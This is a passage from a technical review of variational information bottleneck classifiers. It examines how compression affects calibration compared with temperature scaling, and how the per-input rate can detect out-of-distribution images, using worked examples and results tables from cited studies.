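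A small gap does not guarantee high accuracy either. A collapsed network has a gap of about zero because it does as badly on the training set as on new pictures. Tavakoli and Bose's VIBs did best at the weakest or second weakest penalty, even though they had only 5,000 pictures per data set and the theory favours strong compression most when training examples are few. Stopping at the best validation epoch may already have prevented most of the overfitting that compression would have reduced.

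## How compression changes calibration

It is still an open question whether compression makes a classifier more accurate, but compression should make it less confident, because the penalty acts on the numbers from which the network computes its probabilities. Modern networks are usually overconfident, so lowering their confidence should improve calibration up to a point.

### Why shrinkage and noise lower confidence

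In a two-class classifier, the last layer turns the representation into a score called the logit, and the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). A logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of 4 gives 98%.

The rate of a single unit is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), so training can lower it by moving the mean μ towards zero or the variance σ² towards 1. Moving the mean towards zero brings the encodings of the two classes closer together and shrinks the logit in proportion. Halving the mean reduces a logit of 4 to 2, which lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%.

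Compression can also raise the noise σ towards 1. The logit then varies between draws of z, and the network averages the resulting probabilities. Suppose the logit has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. A draw one standard deviation above the mean has a logit of 7 and gives a probability of 99.9%, while a draw one below has a logit of 1 and gives 73%. Low draws reduce the probability much more than high draws raise it, so the average over all draws is about 87%. The same noise cuts the confidence at a mean logit of 1 from 73% to 61%, but at a mean logit of 12 the confidence stays above 99.9%.

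Without noise, the last layer could undo the shrinkage by using larger weights, but larger weights also amplify the noise. In the example, about 91% of the draws fall on the correct side of the boundary, so no weight can raise the average confidence above 91%. Doubling the weights gives a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6, which raises the average confidence only from 87% to 90%. The penalty therefore limits how confident the classifier can be, and a larger λ lowers the limit.

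### One network for every λ

The flexible VIB of Kudo and colleagues makes this exact for their quadratic approximation of the objective. For a picture of class y among d classes, the best encoder has

mean = √(1 − λ) · L(y − 1/d)  and  variance = λ in every unit

Here y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and L is a fixed matrix that depends only on the number of classes. The best classifier weights are √(1 − λ)·Lᵀ. Multiplying the two gives the mean logits:

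(1 − λ) · LᵀL(y − 1/d)

The encoder and the classifier each contribute a factor of √(1 − λ), so the mean logits shrink by a factor of 1 − λ. Dividing every logit by a temperature of 1/(1 − λ), which is 1.33 at λ = 0.25, would have the same effect on the means.

With two classes, the mean logit is 2(1 − λ), and its noise has a standard deviation of 2√(λ(1 − λ)). To lift the approximation's 88% limit on confidence, Kudo and colleagues multiply the logits by a constant, chosen so that a perfectly fitted picture has 99.7% confidence at λ = 0. The constant is 2.90 for two classes and 0.80 for ten. The formulas then give these values for a perfectly fitted picture in the two-class case:

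| λ | Mean logit | Noise on the logit | Confidence with shrinkage only | Confidence with shrinkage and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.81 | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 5.23 | 1.74 | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| 0.25 | 4.35 | 2.51 | 98.7% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 94.8% | 80.4% |

Most of the drop in confidence comes from the noise.

Because λ changes only the scale and the noise, a network trained once with a squared error to predict L(y − 1/d) works for every λ. Kudo and colleagues prove that the approximate objective equals a constant minus (1 − λ)/2 times the squared error. The constant depends on λ but not on the network, so reducing the error improves the objective at every λ below 1. On MNIST, this one training run took 439 seconds, compared with 528 for an ordinary VIB at a single λ.

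The value of λ can then be set after training by minimising the cross-entropy on held-out data. Training data is unsuitable because networks are typically already well calibrated on it, as Carrell, Mallinar and Lucas (2022) found in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*. They also found that the calibration error networks add on new data is no larger than the generalisation gap. If a network gets every training picture right, 99.7% confidence is appropriate on those pictures, and compression makes its calibration there worse. If it gets 92% of new pictures right, its average confidence on them should be about 92%, which corresponds to λ = 0.25 in the table, provided the network produces similar logits for new pictures. The best λ therefore depends on how much accuracy the network loses on new data.

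### Results on five data sets

Kudo and colleagues compared the flexible VIB with other methods on four image sets and a set of heart recordings sorted into three rhythm types. To fit the calibration methods, they set aside 1,000 test examples from each image set and the heart recordings of three patients. Two of these methods adjust the outputs of a trained network. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, and isotonic regression fits a rising step curve that maps old probabilities to new ones. For the ordinary VIB, they trained networks at 15 values of λ between 0.000001 and 1 and kept the one with the lowest held-out ECE. All the VIB methods averaged predictions over 30 draws. The table gives the ECE in percent.

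| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Heart rhythms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 1.20 | 8.72 | 10.66 | 7.06 | 2.56 | 6.04 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.46 | 1.03 | 1.97 | 1.44 | 3.20 | 1.62 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.24 | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.99 | 1.27 |
| VIB, best of several λ | 0.58 | 2.36 | 2.58 | 2.25 | 0.82 | 1.72 |
| Flexible VIB, λ = 0 | 0.28 | 5.36 | 9.29 | 2.09 | 5.11 | 4.43 |
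| Flexible VIB, best of several λ | 0.31 | 2.30 | 3.70 | 0.50 | 2.57 | 1.88 |
| Flexible VIB, λ tuned continuously | 0.29 | 1.78 | 1.77 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.02 |

The first row shows how overconfident the ordinary networks were. On CIFAR-10, the network was 87.94% accurate and had an ECE of 10.66%. If it had been 100% confident in every prediction, its ECE would have been 12.06%.

The flexible VIB has the lowest average, but simpler methods did better on three of the five sets. Isotonic regression was best on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and temperature scaling was best on Fashion-MNIST. Most of the flexible VIB's lead over temperature scaling comes from the heart recordings, where temperature scaling made the network's calibration worse. On the four image sets, the averages are 1.10% for the flexible VIB and 1.23% for temperature scaling. The heart result may also depend on which patients were held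 out, since there was only one held-out group of three.

Continuous tuning mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the heart data. The 15 values of λ included none between 0.01 and 0.1, so the best setting may often have been in that range.

### How much compression calibration needs

Fischer plotted accuracy against confidence for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, in bins 5 percentage points wide, after 2,000, 20,000 and 40,000 training steps. All the networks in the plots began underconfident and became overconfident. With strong compression, at ρ = 0 (λ = 0.5), the VIB and CEB networks were almost perfectly calibrated after 20,000 steps and ended only slightly overconfident. At ρ = 2 (λ = 0.12), both were nearly as overconfident as the network without a bottleneck.

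This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation of overconfidence, since a stronger penalty sooner offsets the gain from becoming more confident. The plots don't include ECE values, and the strongly compressed VIB was better calibrated but noticeably less accurate. In the 2026 sweep by Tavakoli and Bose, by contrast, VIBs had an ECE of only 3% to 4% at λ around 0.005. The amount of compression needed for good calibration therefore varies a lot between networks and data sets.

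### Is the penalty just an expensive temperature?

Temperature scaling needs only one ordinary network and one extra number, the temperature. If the bottleneck's compression penalty only lowers confidence on every input, training with it takes more computation to get the same effect.

This is nearly true for the flexible VIB. Its noise has the same size for every picture and affects all classes alike, so averaging over many draws leaves the most probable class unchanged. λ changes only the confidence, as a temperature does. Kudo and colleagues' results agree with this, with an average accuracy of 92.35% at λ = 0 and 92.38% at the best λ for each data set.

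Constant noise also lowers confidence much as a temperature does. A standard approximation replaces noise of standard deviation s on the logit with a temperature of √(1 + πs²/8). For s = 3 the temperature is 2.13, and a logit of 4 gives 87%, the same as averaging over the noise. The two differ at high logits, such as 12, where the temperature gives 99.6% and the noise about 99.96%. The flexible VIB's lead over temperature scaling could come from this difference, or from training with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Kudo and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to the network trained with squared error, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

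An ordinary VIB can in principle do more than temperature scaling, because its encoder learns a separate σ for each picture. It could add a lot of noise to an ambiguous picture and little to a clear one with the same logit, whereas temperature scaling would treat them alike. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, analyse a case where this matters. When classes overlap, some inputs are ambiguous, but a network that has memorised its training labels can be as certain about them as about the rest. Chidambaram and Ge note that modified training methods often outperform temperature scaling.

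Kudo and colleagues found no such advantage for the ordinary VIB. Its average ECE was 1.72%, against 1.62% for temperature scaling, even though it needed 15 training runs per data set. It did much better on the heart recordings but worse on all four image sets.

### When compression makes recalibration harder

Temperature scaling takes little compute, so one could also apply it to a compressed network. Whether this gives better calibration than scaling an uncompressed network depends on what the compression removed. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, call one network more calibratable than another if it is better calibrated after the same correction. They found that stronger regularisation can make networks less calibratable.

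They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay. As weight decay increased, the uncorrected ECE fell and then rose again. The ECE after temperature scaling got worse, although it was nearly always lower than the uncorrected ECE. Choosing the weight decay with the best uncorrected ECE therefore gave worse final calibration than ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. They also compared stronger weight decay with ordinary training for two networks on four image datasets, and the ECE after temperature scaling was higher with stronger weight decay in all eight comparisons. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 2.61% to 4.60% for one network and from 2.73% to 4.04% for the other, while accuracy improved by about 3.5 points for both.

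To find where calibration worsened, they froze the trained network, put a linear classifier on the features at different depths, and applied temperature scaling. With depth, the ECE first fell and then rose sharply in the last few layers. In the 18-layer network, going from layer 15 to layer 17 added only 0.14 points of accuracy but raised the ECE considerably.

Wang and Zhang attribute this to over-compression. They trained decoders to reconstruct the input from each layer and found that reconstruction became much worse in the same top layers, especially with strong weight decay. But their networks have no noise, so these measurements, like the earlier plots of I(X;Z), mostly reflect how the features cluster. The evidence is also correlational, because it comes from comparing networks that differ in weight decay.

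A small example shows why clustering could have this effect. Suppose half the pictures are easy, with 95% of predictions correct, and half are hard, with 60% correct. If their logits are 14.7 and 2.0, a temperature of 5 gives 95% confidence to the easy pictures and 60% to the hard ones, which is perfect calibration. Suppose compression then pulls the hard pictures towards the centre of their predicted class and raises their logit to 10. The two logits are now too close for any single temperature to calibrate both groups. The temperature that minimises cross-entropy, about 8.75, gives 84% confidence to the easy pictures and 76% to the hard ones, with an ECE of 13%.

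The two findings are therefore compatible. A bottleneck improves the uncorrected ECE because it lowers confidence, but it makes later correction harder if it also removes the information that separates easy pictures from hard ones. Stronger weight decay has both effects. For a bottleneck, the second effect should depend on whether the encoder keeps doubtful pictures close to the class boundary, but neither Fischer nor Kudo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on their compressed networks.

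Wang and Zhang's remedy is to train the top layers for less time by freezing the network in stages from the top down. After temperature scaling, this gave a lower ECE than ordinary training in seven of the eight comparisons, and on CIFAR-100 it reduced ECE from 2.61% to 0.93%. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, object that the method is very sensitive to the architecture and data set and can even prevent convergence. They keep the trained features and retrain only the classifier, switching off a random selection of its weights in each epoch. In a first test, they masked the weights of a finished classifier without retraining it, which lowered its confidence, but strong masking also reduced accuracy, much as heavy noise does in a VIB.

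Fine-tuned language models may have a similar limit. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models move from a calibratable regime to a non-calibratable one as fine-tuning for better performance continues.

### Calibration when the data change

Temperature scaling adjusts a network using one set of held-out data, and Ni and colleagues note that the method becomes unreliable when later inputs come from a different distribution. A bottleneck could help if it discards features that predict the label only in the training data.

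*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) tests this with methods that train on several environments (data sets collected under different conditions). Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. One variant adds a bottleneck penalty on the variance of the features. In the paper's objective, this is the variance of the network's output, so the penalty pulls the logits together directly instead of using a noisy encoder and a rate.

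The first test used coloured digits. The network had to tell digits below five from the others, and colour was a misleading clue. In the two training environments, 10% and 20% of the low digits were green, and in the test environment 90% were. Strengthening the bottleneck penalty improved accuracy and ECE in the test environment, bringing ECE close to its value on familiar data. A network that relied on colour would be confidently wrong in the test environment, so these results suggest the penalty made the network use colour less.

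The other tests used digits rotated by different angles, pictures in different artistic styles (PACS) and photographs from four collections (VLCS). The researchers stopped training early to give the methods similar accuracy in the test environment, then measured the variance of the ECE between environments, which the table shows in squared percentage points.

| Method | Rotated digits | PACS | VLCS | Average |
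|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.21 | 19.86 | 17.97 | 13.35 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRMv1) | 3.61 | 23.62 | 65.99 | 31.07 |
| The same with a bottleneck | 0.17 | 22.10 | 5.80 | 9.36 |
| A game-theoretic variant | 4.37 | 16.73 | 6.49 | 9.22 |

Adding the bottleneck reduced the variance on all three sets, most clearly on the rotated digits and VLCS, although ordinary training was slightly more consistent on PACS. Yoshida and Naganuma report that the bottleneck variant has the most consistent calibration, but the game-theoretic variant has a slightly lower average variance. Low variance does not guarantee good calibration, since a network that is 20 points overconfident everywhere has a variance of zero. In their experiments, though, the networks with consistent calibration were usually the well-calibrated ones.

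### Bottlenecks on pretrained models

Researchers now often add a bottleneck to the output of a large pretrained model instead of training a whole network with one. The penalty then adds little computation, but its effect on calibration is mixed. *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (2026) reports results for bottlenecked classifiers on three sets of EEG recordings of electrical activity in the brain. On one set, the main bottleneck version had an ECE of 2.9%, worse than the 2.4% of a plain linear classifier. On another it was slightly better, at 11.7% against 12.6%. On the third it was much better, at 1.8% against 5.1%, but a different classifier without a bottleneck reached 2.6%.

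*Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) combines the bottleneck with evidential learning for language models. An evidential classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, adds 1 to each amount, and divides by the total to get probabilities. If a question has four possible answers and the model has 6 units of evidence for one and none for the rest, the amounts become 7, 1, 1 and 1, so the first answer has a probability of 70%. With 96 units, the probability is 97%. Ordinary evidential training tends to push the evidence to extreme values, which makes the model overconfident.

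Li and colleagues use the model's scores, before it converts them into evidence, as the representation Z. The model outputs a mean and a spread for each score, and the penalty is the rate against a standard normal. A mean of μ adds ½μ² to the rate, so a mean of 6 adds 18 nats and a mean of 96 adds 4,608. Placing Z at the output removes the need for a learned classifier after it, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is fixed. The method adds less than 2% to the language model's computing time.

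At test time, the method averages the sampled logits before computing probabilities, which cancels most of the noise. In the two-class example with a mean logit of 4 and noise of 3, averaging 20 logits gives a confidence of about 98%, compared with 87% when averaging probabilities as VIB does. The method must therefore lower confidence mainly by keeping the logits small.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They report better calibration than with ordinary fine-tuning or other evidential methods, at about the same accuracy. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with that study, reports less favourable results for the method. It tested Qwen2-7B, an open model from 2024, also on six sets of questions.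 The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | ARC-C | ARC-E | CSQA | OBQA | RACE | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.05 | 4.74 | 14.38 | 9.55 | 5.63 | 4.75 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.35 | 1.53 | 3.54 | 4.13 | 2.73 | 3.07 |
| Evidential bottleneck | 4.88 | 3.90 | 5.61 | 9.37 | 3.84 | 2.89 |

The bottleneck improved calibration over ordinary fine-tuning on all six datasets, but temperature scaling did better on five of them. On OBQA, the bottleneck hardly helped.

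Akturk and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to the bottleneck model. Scaling had lowered the ordinary model's cross-entropy on ARC-C from 2.08 to 0.50 nats, but it changed the bottleneck model's by at most 0.014 nats on any set, because the penalty had already made most of the correction that scaling can make. After scaling, the bottleneck model still had higher cross-entropy than the ordinary model on ARC-C, CSQA and SciQ. The gap was largest on ARC-C, where the bottleneck model's cross-entropy was at least 0.53 nats, against 0.50 for the ordinary model. Wang and Zhang describe the same pattern, although the different loss used in evidential training could also explain it.

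A further temperature did not help, but Akturk and colleagues lowered the cross-entropy by adding the logits of a smaller fine-tuned model, Qwen2-1.5B, to those of the large one. They fitted one weight for each model on held-out questions, and found that a few hundred labelled examples were enough. The cross-entropy was lower than with temperature scaling alone on all six sets. The method also improved the bottleneck model on all six, by up to 0.064 nats.

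## Using the rate to detect unfamiliar inputs

Good calibration on familiar inputs does not guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar ones. A VIB network offers another number for each picture, which does not depend on the classifier's output. This is the picture's own rate:

R(x) = D(p(z|x)‖r(z))

Training uses only the average of R(x) over the training pictures, but the value for a single picture can serve as a detection score. Training fits the reference r(z) to the encodings of the training pictures, so a learned reference is a density model of encodings, high where those pictures often land and low elsewhere. A picture that the encoder places in a low-density region gets a high rate. The reference models the density of only the few numbers in Z, whereas an invertible network models the density of the whole picture.

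### Strange pictures and ambiguous pictures

The usual alternative to the rate is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is high when they are spread across several classes. The two measures can give different results. Suppose Z is a single number, the encoder adds noise of variance 1, and the classes shirt, coat and handbag are centred at +1, −1 and +10. The reference is an equal mixture of the three, and the classifier applies Bayes' rule.

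| Picture | Mean of its encoding | Rate in nats | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shirt | 1 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Shirt that could be a coat | 0 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary handbag | 10 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| Odd handbag | 15 | 13.60 | 0.00 |

The ambiguous shirt has the highest entropy and the lowest rate, because it lies between two overlapping clusters where the reference is dense. The odd handbag lies far from all the training data, but the nearest cluster is the handbags, so the classifier labels it a handbag with near certainty. A detector based on entropy would flag the shirt and accept the handbag.

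Alemi and colleagues found such cases in the Fashion-MNIST test set in 2018. Some pictures had a low rate, but the network split its prediction about equally between two classes. A handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate, but the network classified it correctly and very confidently. Ambiguous pictures can also have high rates. In a version of the network with a two-dimensional Z, the ten pictures with the highest rates lay either near class boundaries or far from the dense regions. Two of them showed two pairs of trousers instead of one, and the network classified both pictures correctly.

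### The 2018 study

The researchers used a small residual network whose encoder produced a three-dimensional Gaussian for each picture. The baseline was the same residual network with an ordinary classifier on top. They used no regularisation apart from the bottleneck, and they do not give their value of λ. Accuracy was 92.8% for the VIB network and 92.9% for the baseline. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence in 20 bins, showed that the baseline was overconfident and the VIB network better calibrated, though they report no ECE.

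They then mixed the Fashion-MNIST test images with each of four sets of unfamiliar images and measured how well each score separated the two. They also tried the baseline's entropy at a temperature of 100 as a score. The table shows the AUROC in percent.

| Strange inputs | Baseline, entropy | Baseline, entropy at temperature 100 | VIB, entropy | VIB, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.3 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.6 |
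| MNIST digits | 73.2 | 88.9 | 83.2 | 92.7 |
| Clothes flipped left to right | 66.0 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Clothes flipped upside down | 85.6 | 92.1 | 86.4 | 89.7 |

The rate beat the ordinary entropy of both networks on all four sets. Temperature scaling beat the rate on noise and upside-down clothes but did clearly worse on digits. The two were about level on left-right flips, where the rate's slight lead disappears if the detector uses the scaled baseline's highest probability, which scores 68.9%, instead of its entropy.

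The rate looks a little better at a fixed threshold. When each detector accepted 95% of the familiar pictures, the rate let through 27.3% of the digits and 34.4% of the upside-down clothes, against 41.9% and 38.5% for the scaled baseline. The scaled baseline was much better on noise, letting through 0.6% against the rate's 9.6%. The researchers report that a high temperature also improved detection with the VIB network's entropy, but they give no figures, so the table compares a scaled baseline with an unscaled VIB.

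Scores for left-right flips were low because most flipped Fashion-MNIST images, such as T-shirts, still look like ordinary examples of their class. The rate rose sharply only for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which nearly all point left in the dataset. A detector that caught every flipped shoe and guessed on the other seven classes would have an AUROC of about 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%, close to what all the methods reached.

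The good result at temperature 100 needs some explanation, since this temperature is far too high for calibration. It makes the ten probabilities almost equal, and the entropy is then approximately

H ≈ ln 10 − V/(2T²)

where V is the variance of the ten logits and T the temperature. Ranking pictures by this entropy is the same as ranking them by how little their logits vary. Strange inputs probably activate fewer of the features the network has learned, which keeps their logits small and similar.

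This score is much worse at finding the network's mistakes. Suppose one picture has a logit of 10 for shirt and 10 for coat, and another has 10 for handbag only, with all other logits at zero. The variance of the logits is 16 for the ambiguous picture and 9 for the clear one, so at temperature 100 the ambiguous picture looks more certain. The baseline's AUROC for separating misclassified test pictures from correctly classified ones fell from 91.3% at the normal temperature to 74.7% at 100.

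Entropy beat the rate at this task too, with 91.2% against 84.7% in the VIB network. Mistakes on familiar pictures happen mostly where classes overlap, and those regions can be dense. A system that needs to catch both strange inputs and doubtful ones therefore needs both the rate and entropy. The VIB's entropy was no better than the baseline's. Alemi and colleagues did not find this surprising, because if the network had produced a clear sign of its mistakes on familiar data, training could have used that sign to reduce them.

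One column in the study's tables is misleading. It reports average precision for detecting unfamiliar images and is marked as higher-is-better, but even the best detectors score around 31%. With equal numbers of unfamiliar and familiar images, the lowest possible value is 1 − ln 2, or 30.7%, which a detector gets by ranking every unfamiliar image last. The column was probably computed with the sign of the detection scores reversed, which would make lower values better.

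### How much compression detection can take

Fischer repeated the test in 2020 with his Fashion-MNIST networks, which had a four-dimensional Z. CEB trains without the reference distribution needed to compute the rate, so he fitted one to each CEB network with a separate optimiser, which did not affect the network. He also added images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that makes the classifier wrong. The table gives the AUROC in percent and, in brackets, the percentage of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. The detector uses entropy for the plain network and the rate for the others.

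| Strange inputs | Plain network | VIB, ρ = 4 (λ = 0.018) | VIB, ρ = 0 (λ = 0.5) | CEB, ρ = 0 (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93.5 (35.8) | 100.0 (0.0) | 57.1 (80.6) | 100.0 (0.0) |
| MNIST digits | 88.4 (59.0) | 100.0 (0.0) | 66.7 (12.3) | 94.4 (0.1) |
| Upside-down clothes | 88.6 (66.8) | 100.0 (0.0) | 52.7 (17.3) | 90.7 (0.0) |
| Attacked images | 90.7 (15.4) | 100.0 (0.0) | 98.7 (0.0) | 99.7 (0.0) |

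Some of these numbers cannot all be right. Let f be the share of strange inputs that pass. A random familiar picture falls below the threshold with probability 0.95, and a random strange one falls above it with probability 1 − f. Whenever both happen, the strange picture has the higher score, so

AUROC ≥ 0.95 × (1 − f)

For VIB at ρ = 0, the AUROC must be at least 83% on digits and 78% on upside-down clothes, but the table has 66.7% and 52.7%. For CEB, it must be at least 95% on upside-down clothes, but the table has 90.7%. CEB's 94.4% on digits is also slightly too low. Averaging over several networks cannot explain these discrepancies, because the inequality also holds for averages.

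The error is probably in the AUROC column, since the average precision in Fischer's table agrees with the pass rates. On digits and upside-down clothes, average precision is 91.1% and 91.3% for the strongly compressed VIB, and 99.9% and 100.0% for CEB.

Too much compression hurt detection, but by this measure it did so severely only on noise, where the strongly compressed VIB was barely better than chance by every measure. It let through 12% of digits and 17% of upside-down clothes, which is far worse than the VIB at ρ = 4 but much better than the plain network's 59% and 67%.

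Fischer's explanation is that the VIB at ρ = 0 had lost label information, as its lower accuracy also showed. He concludes that keeping more than the minimum necessary information may not harm detection, but keeping less does. In the extreme case of a collapsed network, the encoder's output equals the reference for every input, so every rate is zero and the AUROC is 50%.

Detection can fail well before that. With a standard normal reference, the picture from the earlier training example, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, has a rate of 0.82 nats. A noise image that triggers none of the encoder's features might get a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. Its rate would then be close to zero, so it would look more familiar than the clothes. Fischer used a mixture of Gaussians as the reference, so the effect would be less clear-cut there.

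CEB did well at the same λ, probably because its penalty does not push the classes towards each other. Their clusters can stay far apart, which leaves empty space where unusual encodings are easier to detect.

Fischer tabulates detection scores for only three of his 14 combinations of method and ρ, so his results do not show where between ρ = 0 and ρ = 4 the VIB's detection recovers. The perfect scores at ρ = 4 are hard to reconcile with the 2018 study, in which a similar network reached 92.7% on digits and 89.7% on upside-down clothes. Even the plain networks' scores on digits differ by 15 points between the two studies. Small changes in training seem to affect detection a great deal, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

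### Inputs with the same encoding

However well λ is chosen, the rate can miss unfamiliar pictures because it depends on the picture only through the encoder's output. The 2018 network's encoder reduced 784 pixels to nine numbers, three for the means and six for the variances and covariances. If an unfamiliar picture and a familiar one produce the same nine numbers, they have the same rate and the same class probabilities, and no score computed from Z can tell them apart. Pictures with different encodings can also have the same rate, because the rate reduces the nine numbers to one.

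*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* uses Fano's inequality to put a number on such losses. Let D record whether an input is strange or familiar, with both equally common. For any detector that uses only Z, the error rate e must satisfy

H_b(e) ≥ ln 2 − I(D;Z)

where H_b(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e). If Z holds 0.1 nats about D, the detector is wrong at least 28% of the time. An error rate of 5% requires at least 0.49 nats.

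The bottleneck objective does not reward the encoder for keeping those 0.49 nats. The loss covers only training pictures, which are all familiar, so D never varies during training. Whether the encoder places a digit far from the clothes depends on how the features it learned for clothes happen to respond to digits. This is a weaker basis for detection than it may seem from the good scores on MNIST.

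Yang and colleagues, whose theorem on single-domain training sets appears in the first section, tested how much of this information ordinary classification training loses. Using a nearest-neighbour score on the frozen features of DINOv2, they wrongly accepted 0.9% of images from other domains at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. After they fine-tuned the same model to classify the training images, this rose to 25.4%. Both figures are averages over ten data sets.

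The failures include cases that look trivial to a person. A residual network trained on images of colon tissue, with low confidence as the sign of a strange input, let through 38.2% of MNIST digits and 96.1% of texture photographs. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for MNIST, but that is the average over eight outside sets.)

They remedy this by keeping the lost information in a separate model. A filter first rejects any input that lies too far from the training pictures in DINOv2's frozen features, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training set. A detector based on the classifier's own features then checks the rest for unseen classes. For the residual network, with nearest-neighbour scores in both stages, the filter cut the share of outside images accepted from 25.8% to 2.5%. Detection of unseen classes from the same domain hardly changed.

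The filter worked poorly when trained on photographs of rocks, letting through 52.5% of outside images. This training set contains outliers, such as a marble countertop, which raise the threshold. Accepting 98% of training pictures instead of 99% reduced the share of outside images that passed to 27.9%. A similar filter could screen inputs to a VIB network, which could then compress as strongly as accuracy allows.

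### Bottleneck features built after training

Another approach leaves the classifier alone and applies the bottleneck to its finished features. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend a method they first presented in 2025. They take a feature Z from a trained network and look for a noisy new feature Z̃ that minimises

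−[D(p₁‖p₀) + D(p₀‖p₁)] + α·[I(Z;Z̃) − β·I(Z̃;D)]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of Z̃ for familiar and strange inputs, and D again records whether an input is familiar or strange. The divergences reward separation between the two distributions. In the bottleneck term, D replaces the class label, so compression removes whatever does not help to recognise strange inputs. This avoids the conflict in VIB, where the penalty can remove the information a detector needs.

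A simple Gaussian case shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the feature has variance 1, with a mean that differs by 1 between familiar and strange inputs, and Z̃ is W·Z plus noise of variance 1. The separation is W²/(1 + W²), which keeps growing with W, so without a penalty there is no best W. The compression term is ½ ln(1 + W²). Leaving out the β term, the optimum is

1 + W² = 2/α

This gives W = 1.73 at α = 0.5 and W = 1 at α = 1. For α ≥ 2 the best W is zero, and the feature collapses as it does in an over-compressed VIB.

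The distribution of unfamiliar inputs is unknown in practice, so Mondal and colleagues tried three assumptions about it and computed the best average Z̃ as a function of Z for each. Under strong compression, the function levels off at large values of Z. This resembles ReAct, a detection method that clips large activations because unfamiliar inputs tend to cause spikes. When the assumed distribution has heavier tails, the function sets small values to zero, as some other methods do. The theory therefore offers an explanation for techniques that researchers had found by trial and error.

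The detector they recommend depends less on the bottleneck than this derivation suggests. It passes every feature through a piecewise linear function with three pieces, then computes a standard score from the resulting logits. The bottleneck suggested the family of functions, but they tune the function's seven parameters directly for the best AUROC on a sample of familiar and unfamiliar images.

They compared it with about 20 other detectors on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. The table shows the AUROC in percent, averaged over several sets of unfamiliar images, for four networks trained on different data.

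| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 89.8 | 78.6 | 87.9 | 81.6 |
| ReAct | 89.3 | 80.5 | 88.8 | 87.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2 | 81.7 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| Three-piece function | 91.4 | 80.6 | 89.6 | 89.0 |

The three-piece function was the only method to rank in the top three on all four. For the ImageNet networks, however, the unfamiliar images used for tuning came from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five test sets. This follows the benchmark's rules, but a user who cannot collect similar unfamiliar inputs may see a smaller gain. On eight sets of altered images, including corrupted, adversarial and computer-generated ones, the function averaged 71.2%, slightly behind temperature scaling at 71.7%.

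*EOOD* (2025) also works on already trained networks and cites the bottleneck as motivation. It selects one block of layers and uses that block's conditional entropy as the score.

### Bottleneck-trained classifiers in current benchmarks

These larger comparisons do not include bottleneck-trained classifiers. The detectors in the OpenOOD tables of Mondal and colleagues all use networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Yang and colleagues trained theirs with cross-entropy or a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of same-class pictures together. Neither type of network has a noisy encoder, so there is no rate to use as a score.

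Recent tests that do include bottleneck-trained networks can be very small. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) compared six bottleneck methods on a single task, telling MNIST digits from random noise. The paper's own method estimates the label information by training a second network to distinguish matching pairs of representation and label from shuffled ones. It reached an AUROC of 100.0%, compared with 94.6% for VIB and about 86% for the two methods with a squared penalty.

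Noise was the easiest of the four tests for the rate in the 2018 study, so a perfect score on it is weak evidence that the rate works in harder cases. The VIB in this comparison reached only 97.6% accuracy on MNIST, while the original VIB reached 98.87% in 2016. The comparison also does not include a network without a bottleneck. Testing the rate on OpenOOD would require training VIB or CEB networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at several values of λ and fitting a reference distribution to each. Fischer and Alemi trained CEB networks on both data sets in 2020, but to study accuracy and robustness.

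## Putting a bottleneck on an invertible network

The rate can miss an out-of-distribution image because the encoder may map it to the same few numbers as a familiar one. An invertible network never maps two different inputs to the same output. The review *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) reports that an invertible residual network came close to the accuracy of an ordinary one on ImageNet, so a good classifier may not need to discard much information.

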